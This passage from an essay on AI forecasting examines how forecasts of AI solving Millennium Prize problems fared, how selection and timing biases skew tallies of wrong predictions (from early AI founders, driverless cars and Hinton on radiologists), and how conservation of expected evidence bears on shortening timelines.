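| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists in solving one, under the prize rules | 277 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | "No" for 2027; the rest open |
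| Todd | AI solves one by December 2027 | 1 | 7% | A miss, by Todd's own account |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently, with peer-reviewed publication | 17 | 50% by December 2035 | Open |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | An answer to the Riemann hypothesis | — | About 2035 | Clear miss |

The 17 forecasters in the second-to-last row moved in the wrong direction. In January 2025, when there were 14 of them, Metaculus showed a median of December 2033 and a 39% chance before 2030. By June 2026 that chance had fallen to 26.5%, although AI had become much better at mathematics. With so few forecasters, a few new or revised forecasts could have caused the drop.

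Two play-money markets from July 2025 show how much a forecast can depend on the answer options. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 55% on 2025–2029 and offered a single option for the following 20 years. The other, with the same title in different capitals, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, split roughly the same 20 years into four options and put only 31% on 2025–2029. Few people may have traded in either market, which could explain some of the difference, but people also tend to spread their probability across whatever options they see.

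### Which forecasts were wrong

The researchers' forecasts are the easiest to judge because their survey asked only about feasibility and didn't require AI to win a prize or publish in a journal. A median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so how far off they were depends on how wide the distribution was. In 2016, respondents put their 10% date for publishable theorems a fifth of the way from the survey date to the median. If the same proportion held here, the 10% date would be around 2030, so they probably gave success by 2026 less than a 10% chance.

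The Riemann forecast was also clearly wrong, even though forecasters had much better information. They had seen the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other results from OpenAI, and had already moved their date at least several years earlier since July. Allowing for out-of-date forecasts, Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

A named problem is harder to forecast than any one of six. If each of the six open problems has the same independent chance p of falling by some date, the chance that at least one falls is

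1 − (1 − p)⁶

If the problems were independent and equally likely to be solved, a 20% chance for the group would correspond to less than 4% for each problem. They are not independent, because a system that can solve one is more likely to solve others. Still, a person could have found an AI solution to Navier–Stokes unsurprising and been astonished by one to the Riemann hypothesis.

The prize rules make LEAP's forecasts much harder to score. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. A qualifying outlet must publish it, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Nobody had published a solution by the end of 2025, so the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the experts' 10% was too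 high under the rules. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, noticed the two-year wait and gave 2%.

The question for 2030 is still open. A solution would have to be published by the end of 2028 and accepted by the end of 2030. OpenAI released a written proof of the Navier–Stokes result but does not intend to claim the prize, and it is unclear whether the Clay Institute would rule on the solution anyway. The Riemann proof may take longer to publish. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the experts' medians.

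If LEAP had asked only whether AI would find a correct proof, 10% by 2027 would have been too low, though events with a 10% chance do happen. Some panellists probably answered that simpler question and others the one with the prize rules, so the median mixes the two. Todd may also have been answering LEAP's question, in which case the 7% that Todd calls "woefully off" will score well.

The word "independently" in Metaculus's question causes a different problem. OpenAI's staff moved agents to the most promising problem, gave them the system's earlier solution to a related one, and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result was controversial. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician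 at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unreleased work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models. This could affect how strictly someone settles the question, though not whether the proof is correct.

In November 2025, 230 Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium Prize Problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Their forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, but not by much. The question was about who would solve the next problem rather than when, so a person could have given that answer while expecting no solution for decades.

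### The reasons for low forecasts

LEAP asked its panellists to explain their forecasts, so it is possible to check the low forecasters' reasoning as well as their numbers.

Many low forecasters relied on history. People had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some of the rest were more than a century old. If problems fell at random at that rate, the chance of at least one solution within t years would be

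1 − e^(−t/25)

From September 2025, this rate gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for the first two dates were almost the same, at 10% and 20%. Their near-term forecast was therefore roughly what one would get by assuming that mathematicians kept up their old pace and AI substantially helped with every solution, though the match may be a coincidence. Mayland preferred to count from when the problems arose, about 100 years ago on average, which gives only about 5% by the end of 2030. Neither rate allowed for AI as a new source of solutions, and AI made both irrelevant within about a year.

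Low forecasters also doubted that success on tests would carry over to research. One mathematician said that olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI was solving less than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Todd similarly doubted that AI would move from known answers to new insights. It was reasonable to distinguish tests from research, but the gap was much smaller than these forecasters thought. OpenAI decided to try the Millennium problems partly because its new model had done unusually well on benchmarks, including mathematical ones.

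Another common argument was that the problems needed deep new ideas that AI could not yet supply. An expert on the panel said AI was getting new results only where a top mathematician would have found them very easy. That may have been accurate in 2025, but it was a poor guide to 2030. The Riemann proof gives the argument about new ideas some support, because Alpöge combined two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting. But Alpöge also says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made suggestions that would astonish other mathematicians. In the Navier–Stokes case, people chose the problem and managed the agents, but the agents found the proof.

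Some panellists expected that AI would need an entirely new architecture, perhaps one combining neural networks with symbolic logic. Neither OpenAI nor Alpöge describes such an architecture. A related worry was that developers can use problems with known answers to train a model to match experts, but have no such problems for training it to surpass them. High forecasters replied that mathematics is verifiable. A checker like Lean can judge a proof that nobody has seen before. OpenAI does not explain how it trained its model, so the result doesn't show whether verification solved this training problem.

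Low forecasters tended to dismiss what companies said about their own progress. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so in a year or a year and a half. Mayland called this statement the largest influence on his forecast. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. Press reports later identified the problem Hassabis meant as Navier–Stokes. He had the right problem and was about two months too early, but another company solved it.

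Only the argument from the prize rules held up well, though some panellists overstated it by treating 2030 as almost impossible too. Others gave low forecasts because they read "substantially assist" strictly. LEAP's test was whether five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Navier–Stokes proof would almost certainly pass that test, so the strict reading was no reason for a low forecast.

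### How much one miss can show

The researchers, Todd and the Metaculus users all failed to foresee the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics, so their errors are closer to one observation than to three. People with inside knowledge were surprised too. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, and its researcher Noam Brown said of the attempt on the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any". Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window. Even a median date of 2035 implies about 0.8%, assuming a constant rate. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

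People also noticed these forecasts because they failed. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of 20 independent events has an 88% chance of seeing at least one happen, and people will remember any that do. In the same round, LEAP's panel forecast drug sales and electricity use, but those forecasts would attract far less attention if they proved right. Similarly, hardly anyone would cite Metaculus's 0.8% for July 2025 as a success.

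Grace's team and LEAP asked these questions well before the result, so nobody could have chosen them because of it. The Riemann hypothesis is especially hard to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called it the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is good evidence against the slowest forecasts of AI mathematics. It is weaker evidence of the typical size of forecasters' errors, because we cannot tell from a single event whether forecasters are generally biased or were very surprised once.

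In the week after the Riemann proof, a real-money market raised its probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The change multiplied the odds by at least 19, so it would be justified only if the week's news was at least 19 times as likely if someone solves P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he thought the original 5% had been too low.

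## Which wrong forecasts get counted

People who argue for earlier timelines usually list advances that surprised forecasters, such as the MATH score of 2022 and the Millennium problems. Forecasters did underestimate these, but someone chose the examples. A person arguing for later timelines could make an equally embarrassing list of overestimates, from forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists to the hopes of AI's founders. A list of wrong forecasts is good evidence of a systematic underestimate only if the people who made it would have included overestimates too, and the objection is that they would not have.

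### How a list becomes lopsided

Part of the problem is that people remember AI's early achievements more easily than its missed deadlines. When AI does something years early, reporters have a date, an announcement and a surprised expert to quote. There is no particular day on which to report that it still can't do something, such as fold laundry well. People therefore hear about early arrivals repeatedly, but about most late ones only if they look for them.

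Question writers can also bias the record, even if everyone remembers every forecast. They like tests that a computer can mark and whose scores seem likely to change, because a question about a score that will stay near zero is dull. Radiology shows how much this choice can matter. The economist Joshua Gans relays a finding that most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, and adds that AI has done well where there are plenty of clean, labelled pictures. Benchmark builders need such pictures too. A 2016 forecasting question about spotting lung nodules would have covered the part of radiology where AI was about to do well, while a question about reading any scan, without being told what to look for, would have covered the part where progress was slow.

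Forecasters know which benchmark they are forecasting, so if the score comes in far above their range, they were wrong about that benchmark, even if it was one where progress was fast. Choosing such benchmarks does affect how far one can generalise from the error.

Some people leave out forecasts that proved too fast because they are making a case, but it can also happen innocently because many of these forecasts are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from past long-range forecasts and found it difficult, partly because people had often worded them too vaguely to judge. It is hard to tell whether a forecast of "within a generation" was right, whereas a benchmark forecast has a number and a deadline. Anyone assembling a scored record will therefore start with recent benchmarks, and may miss many of the most spectacular overestimates,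 which are older and vaguer.

The last problem is timing, and it remains even when people keep a complete list and forget nothing.

### Why early arrivals show up first

Suppose forecasters give median dates for 200 milestones. Ten of the medians are one year away, ten are two years away, and so on up to 20 years. Each milestone is equally likely to arrive in half or twice its median time, so one with a median of eight years arrives after either four or 16 years. These forecasters are unbiased, because every milestone is as likely to come early as late.

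Someone checks the forecasts after five and a half years. If exactly half of each group of ten comes early, they find the following.

| Median time | Milestones | Arrived early | Known to be late | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 6–11 years | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 12–20 years | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 200 | 55 | 25 | 120 |

A milestone that arrives early, at half its median time, is counted as soon as it arrives, but a late one is counted only after its median date has passed. The early arrivals therefore include milestones with medians of up to 11 years, while the known late ones all have medians of five years or less. The tally is 55 early and 25 late, even though none of the forecasts were biased.

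The record looks even more lopsided if you count only what AI has already done. Ten of the 25 late milestones have happened by the time of the count, so the count includes 65 achievements, of which 55 (85%) came early.

If the checker counts only the 50 milestones whose median dates have passed, 25 are early and 25 are late, as it should be. Waiting also works, but the full tally takes 20 years to even out. After ten years, it is 100 early and 50 late.

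### The timing problem in the surveys

The same thing happened when Scott Alexander scored Grace's surveys in mid-2023. His table in Asterisk shows six milestones from the 2016 survey that AI reached before the median date, but all six had medians of 2026, which was still in the future. Nine milestones in the table had medians up to the end of 2022. AI reached one of them (poker) in the median year, three up to a year late, and five not at all by the time of scoring. Alexander found an even balance overall, but counting only these nine shows forecasts that expected progress too soon.

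Keeping only the earliest medians probably overcorrects, because it keeps too many forecasts that underestimated a task's difficulty. In the invented example, the forecasts for the next few years are as good as the rest. But real researchers misjudge how hard tasks are, and the tasks they expect soonest will include many that are harder than they thought, such as beating the best Angry Birds players. A better check will be possible at the end of 2026, when 28 of the 32 median dates will have passed. AI already seems to have done two of the other four tasks, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, decades early.

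The 2022 survey's tally of nine milestones early and none late is weak evidence of underestimation by itself. Every median forecast was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have counted as late in 2023. The respondents' probabilities are a better test. AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey, and it reached six of the other 29 within about a year. If respondents had given each of those 29 a 10% chance, about three should have happened, and they gave at least five of the six less than that. Respondents therefore still underestimated progress after allowing for timing, but by much less than the tally suggests, and ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the six.

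### The founders of AI

Forecasts that AI would progress faster than it did date back to the start of the field. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many published predictions and judged that hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to redesign themselves would set off an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first guess. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

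One reason for this optimism was a belief that chess contained the essence of human thought. If it did, a program that played great chess would have most of what it needed for everything else. Some researchers also assumed that it would not take long to find out how the mind works.

This list of overestimates is selected too, and some of its most quoted entries are weak examples. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but the passage is about comparative advantage. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some manual work, in operating equipment such as earth-movers, and in face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's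 quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Doubters also published fewer dated forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers did not mention how fast the field would move, and suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an exception in 1965, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, even warned in 1963 that prophecies about technology "more often than not, are far too conservative". His reason was that people extend straight lines while technology grows exponentially, a mistake Todd made with benchmark scores more than 60 years later.

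A 1972 survey gives a more balanced picture than the quotations do. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. A majority therefore expected it by 2022, which most people think was too early, given the systems of that year. The usual story about the field's early hype leaves out the 42% who expected it to take longer.

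### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database rather than well-known quotations. Two researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date. In 34 of the 95, that date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, whether the person was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the people who made them had looked about as far ahead as everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors, and that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. AI Impacts likewise treats how similar old and new predictions are as weak evidence that forecasters do not respond much to developments in the field.

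They also tested a joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

One of the study's best-known findings, its comparison of experts with non-experts, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that it relied on a spreadsheet column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Good and three other people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

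The answer therefore depends on whose predictions a database contains. In an edited version of the collection, Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts worked with an institute with close ties to those futurists. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

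Timing also distorts this record, but in the opposite direction from the milestones. All these predictions concern one event, which had not happened by 2012. A prediction of human-level AI by 1994 had already failed by then, while a prediction for 2080 was still open, even if it turns out to be 50 years too late. Every failure in the database was therefore a prediction that was too early, and the other 80 predictions were still open. This is partly why people commonly believe that AI researchers always expect AI too soon. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, many predictions in the same database will turn out to have been too late.

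### Driverless cars

Promises about driverless cars are easier to check because many came with dates. In August 2016, Ford announced that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry passengers in a commercial service within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Ford limited the promise to "geo-fenced areas", meaning zones with fixed boundaries, but still never launched the service. Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, closed in 2022.

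Elon Musk has given dates for fully autonomous Teslas since at least 2013. Tesla started a limited taxi service in Austin in June 2025, and by November 2026 its cars were driving without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. This is real progress, but it came years after Musk's early dates and still falls short of a car that can drive itself anywhere.

These misses are poor evidence of how outside forecasters judge AI. Ford was predicting its own product and had investors to impress. Another company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service in part of Phoenix in 2020, although its cars kept their steering wheels, so Ford's miss exaggerates how far the technology was behind Ford's schedule. A dozen missed dates from Musk are mostly evidence about him, and they shouldn't count as a dozen separate errors, just as the misses on MATH and MMLU shouldn't count as two.

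### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a famous overestimate of AI progress. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that he said it would take ten years at most.

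The United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did then, but still too few. Their caseload rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Part of the reason is insurance rules rather than the technology, since the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, distinguishes between Hinton's forecast that AI would take over reading scans and his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was plainly wrong. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes to tasks such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching.

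The forecast about reading scans was too fast at five years and is harder to judge at ten. Many radiology systems still detect only one condition each, but broader ones now exist. The developers of *RADAR*, a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations, describe it as expert-level across 18 anatomical structures and 146 kinds of finding. That covers much of one kind of radiology, but only one region of the body.

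In the June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton admitted he had been "way early" and gave two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so demand for radiologists did not fall. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and did nothing but read scans. On another occasion, reported in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton said he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling the original five years would move the date to around 2031.

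Hinton also recalled the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" that other people picked up. Writers add evidence to memorable failures much as they do to memorable surprises, and ten years later they are still adding to this one. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites the forecast alongside a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. But those staff are the technologists who take the scans, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them.

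### Volunteers and respondents

Simon, Ford and Hinton all volunteered their forecasts. People who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to announce a date than people who expect little, so volunteered forecasts will tend to be too early even when the field's forecasts overall are not. The researchers in Grace's surveys and the forecasters in tournaments were answering someone else's questions, and had to answer even if the subject didn't excite them.

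Someone correcting a panel's timeline should therefore rely mainly on the errors of other panels and give little weight to carmakers' promises. Those promises are more useful for correcting the timelines of AI company leaders, who also forecast their own products in public.

As with carbon capture, a rule that people always underestimate new technology would have moved Good's date of 1978 in the wrong direction.

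### Questions fixed in advance

People who argue for earlier timelines have a good reply to much of this. Several of the studies used questions written before the answers were known, and scored every question that had come due, so nobody could add a surprise or drop an overestimate afterwards. Most of these questions also asked about a fixed date, such as the best score on 30 June, so results above and below the forecast became known on the same day.

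Fixing the date also stops people from choosing a convenient moment to check. Levermore and Alexander both scored the 2016 survey in the months after ChatGPT came out, when AI had done ten or eleven of the 32 tasks. ChatGPT accounted for five of them. Someone who scored the survey in October 2022 would have found about half as many, and might have concluded that AI researchers overestimate progress.

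The table shows how the main sets of forecasts measure up.

| Set of forecasts | Set in advance and scored in full? | Fast and slow results known together? | Does an underestimate remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Yes | Yes, if scored by probability | Not overall |
| 2022 survey | Yes | Only if scored by probability | Yes, mostly because of ChatGPT |
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | Yes | Yes | On the two language benchmarks, but not on the two for images and video |
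| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Yes, for questions due by mid-2025 | Yes | On all four questions about AI's abilities |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | Yes, for questions with clear answers | Yes | On benchmarks, but not overall |
| Dillon's Metaculus questions asking when | Yes | No | The tally cannot show it |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Yes | Yes | On revenue and cybersecurity, with mixed results elsewhere |
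| LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 | Todd scored only some of them | Not until the year ends | On mathematics and programming so far |

Selective counting can't explain the underestimates of progress in language and mathematics. They appear in question sets that different people wrote for different purposes, although some of the sets share benchmarks and forecasters. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that forecasts about AI are generally too slow. That claim doesn't hold in the 2016 survey or the Metaculus tournament, both of which covered many kinds of AI progress. It holds in the 2022 survey, which asked about the same milestones as in 2016, but mostly because of ChatGPT.

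The Metaculus tournament also shows that overestimates of progress can be large, just as underestimates can. Prieto found that when forecasters expected too much, they were often very far off. A result below the median forecast was more likely to fall under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as under the 10th. None of the worst misses came from a paper published at the last minute, unlike the MATH result in Steinhardt's contest.

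People can still be selective about which complete set of forecasts they quote. Steinhardt's contest had four questions in its first year, while the Metaculus tournament had 69 with clear answers by mid-2023. People may prefer to quote the contest because "50% when forecasters expected 13%" is more striking than a long list of percentiles.

Fixing questions in advance also leaves their writers to choose which kinds of AI progress get forecast. Nobody has drawn forecasting questions at random from everything that matters about AI, and it is hard to say how anyone would. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the Mathematical Olympiad, rather than household robots or the reading of scans. All four have answers that an examiner can mark. Radiologists spend most of their day on work that has no answer key, and forecasters have been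 asked few questions about how soon AI will do such work.

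## Does expecting shorter timelines mean you should already have them?

Arguments from a track record depend on which forecasts are included, but one argument for shorter timelines seems to avoid this problem. Some people notice that their own timelines keep getting shorter and expect this to continue, so they conclude that they should shorten them now instead of waiting for news whose effect they can already guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about forecasters in general. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a Facebook post in which he describes "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Yudkowsky also wondered whether Metaculus would produce a saner forecast if the question were what its forecast would be in three years.

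The claim that you should already have the shorter timelines you expect rests on a theorem, but the theorem rules out less than people tend to think. A forecaster can be 80% sure of having a shorter timeline next year and still have no reason to change their current one.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H stand for "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035", and let E be some news that may or may not come next year, such as a large jump in AI's time horizon. H can come true with E or without it, so by the law of total probability

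P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability of H given E, or P(H | E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Rearranging this, and doing the same for "not E", gives

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose you will respond to the news by adopting the matching conditional probability, which philosophers call conditionalizing. Your probability for H will then be P(H | E) if the news comes and P(H | not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of your possible future probabilities, each weighted by its chance, and it equals your probability today. The same is true with more than two possible pieces of news, except that the sum has more terms.

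Yudkowsky gives this derivation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates the rule with the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials. Spee wrote that courts took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster makes a milder version of the same mistake if an impressive new AI system would shorten their timeline but a disappointing one would leave it unchanged.

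### The argument in steps

Applied to timelines, the argument runs as follows.

1. My timeline has shortened repeatedly.
2. So I expect it to be shorter in a few years than it is now.
3. A coherent person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.
4. So my present timeline is too long by my own standards, and I should shorten it now.

The third step is the theorem, and it holds for anyone who will respond to news as the derivation assumes. The second step is much less clear. "I expect it to be shorter" can mean that it will probably be shorter or that it will be shorter on average, and the theorem applies only to the average. "Timeline" can mean the probability of arrival by a fixed date, which the theorem covers, or the median date, which it doesn't. Getting from the first step to the second also requires assuming that past revisions predict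 future ones, which no rule of probability guarantees.

### A rise you can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. They think there is an 80% chance that next year's news will raise this to 55%, and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 30%. Their average probability for next year is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 44% + 6% = 50%

This forecaster is coherent even though they will probably shorten their timeline. If they moved to 55% today in anticipation, they would create the mismatch they were trying to avoid, because the average of their possible forecasts for next year would still be 50%.

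The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simpler case in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They are 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point. They can't add that point in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that their confidence will fall by 99 points.

Carlsmith says you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your probability for an event will become x times as large. If your probability is p and you have a chance q of reaching at least xp, then your average future probability is at least q × xp, even if it would fall to zero otherwise. That average has to equal p, so q cannot be more than 1/x. Someone who gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2035 can therefore be at most 50% confident of ever reaching 40%, and at most 25% confident of ever reaching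 80%.

Expecting to have shorter timelines later is some reason to shorten them now. If you are 90% sure that in two years you will give at least a 40% chance of arrival by 2035, your probability today should be at least 36% (0.9 × 0.4). If it is only 20%, your estimates are inconsistent.

The same limit applies to people whose timelines swing back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated the odds for someone who expects their probability to rise from 20% to 30% and fall back ten times. Each rise can have at most a two-thirds chance and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so the whole sequence can have at most about a half-percent chance. Someone who regularly feels optimistic about AI progress one week and sceptical the next should probably average the estimates they make in each mood.

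Your current forecast also affects which way you should expect it to move. Lewis gives the example of the 2022 French election. In January, Metaculus put Emmanuel Macron's chance of winning at 60%. If the evidence so far favours Macron, the next piece probably will too, and it might raise the forecast to 63%. Bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. These average 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad news.

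The invented forecaster from the beginning gave transformative AI a 30% chance by 2035, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050. By Lewis's reasoning, this person should expect to become surer about each date as evidence comes in. The 2035 probability will probably fall and the 2050 probability will probably rise, so there is no single answer to whether the forecaster should expect their timeline to shorten.

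This pattern has exceptions. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You have an 80% chance of passing the first mile without seeing the sign, which would raise your risk to 10%. So you should expect the risk to rise, even though you think you will probably survive.

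Many people's views about whether transformative AI will arrive early follow this pattern. Someone may think progress probably won't stall in the next two years, but even steady progress probably won't produce transformative AI by 2030. Their probability for 2030 should rise while progress continues, then fall as the deadline approaches. They can predict the rise, but like the boat's passenger, they can expect only a small one.

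### Why the median date can drift

People usually state their timelines as a median date, and conservation of expected evidence does not apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster puts a 45% chance on transformative AI arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance on 2060. The median is 2060, because the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until then.

Now suppose that a perfectly reliable source is about to reveal the true date. There is a 45% chance that the forecaster's median will become 2030 and a 55% chance that it will stay at 2060. The expected median is

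0.45 × 2030 + 0.55 × 2060 = 2046.5

This coherent forecaster therefore expects their median to move 13.5 years earlier on average. But they should not move it now, because their probabilities, which are already right by their own standards, put it at 2060.

By contrast, the forecaster's mean date is 2046.5 before the source speaks, and its expected value afterwards is also 2046.5. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, notes that the requirement on probabilities extends to the expected value of any quantity, such as the inches of rain that will fall on Indianapolis the day after tomorrow. An arrival date is such a quantity if the forecaster is certain that the event will eventually happen.

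With a more typical timeline distribution, the median should be expected to move later instead. Most forecasters leave some probability for dates far in the future, which makes the mean later than the median. The forecaster with the 2040 median gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never. Counting that 10% as the year 2150 and spreading the rest evenly within each period gives a mean of about 2056. If the forecaster learned the true date tomorrow, their median would move to that date, which is equally likely to be before or after 2040 but is on average about 16 years later. Real news reveals much less, so the expected change would usually be smaller.

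According to Lewis, such a forecaster's mean date will usually drift towards the most likely dates, which are earlier than the mean when the distribution has a long tail. Occasionally, bad news for AI progress will push the mean much later. The forecaster can therefore expect to shorten the mean date most of the time, without expecting any change on average.

Someone who expects their median to fall hasn't learned much about whether their forecasts are coherent. To check, they should compare their current probability of arrival by a fixed year with the probability they expect to assign to it later.

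### When nothing happens

A forecaster also learns something each year that transformative AI does not arrive. Our example forecaster gave it a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, they have to remove that 15% and scale up the remaining 85%. Their probability for the end of 2035 becomes

(30% − 15%) / 85% ≈ 18%

That is down from 30%, and their median moves from the end of 2040 to about the autumn of 2044. This forecaster is 85% sure of having a longer timeline at the end of 2030 if they learn nothing else in the meantime. There is a 15% chance that AI will have arrived by then, which would make the probability 100%, so the average across the two outcomes is still 30%.

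*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives formulas for this effect. The simplest case is an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. If your probability at time s that it will not happen by the deadline τ is p, then your probability at a later time t, if nothing has happened and you have had no other news, is

p^((τ − t) / (τ − s))

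Suppose that at the end of 2026 you give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Under this formula, if it still hasn't arrived, your probability for that same deadline falls to 37% at the end of 2029 and 21% at the end of 2032. Your median date is always nine years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that old and new predictions put AI a similar number of years away. This pattern is therefore not irrational in itself, although anyone following AI for decades should have learned more than that it had not arrived.

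AI probably doesn't follow the simplest case, because it has to pass through intermediate stages. The essay on the passage of time gives the example of a question about whether India would have 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023, when a 2021 estimate had put the total at 160. India would need a 161st warhead before a 162nd, so not having 200 would mean little early in the year but a lot by December. Similarly, someone who thinks transformative AI is several stages away learns almost nothing from one year without it, and much more from whether AI has reached the stages they expected.

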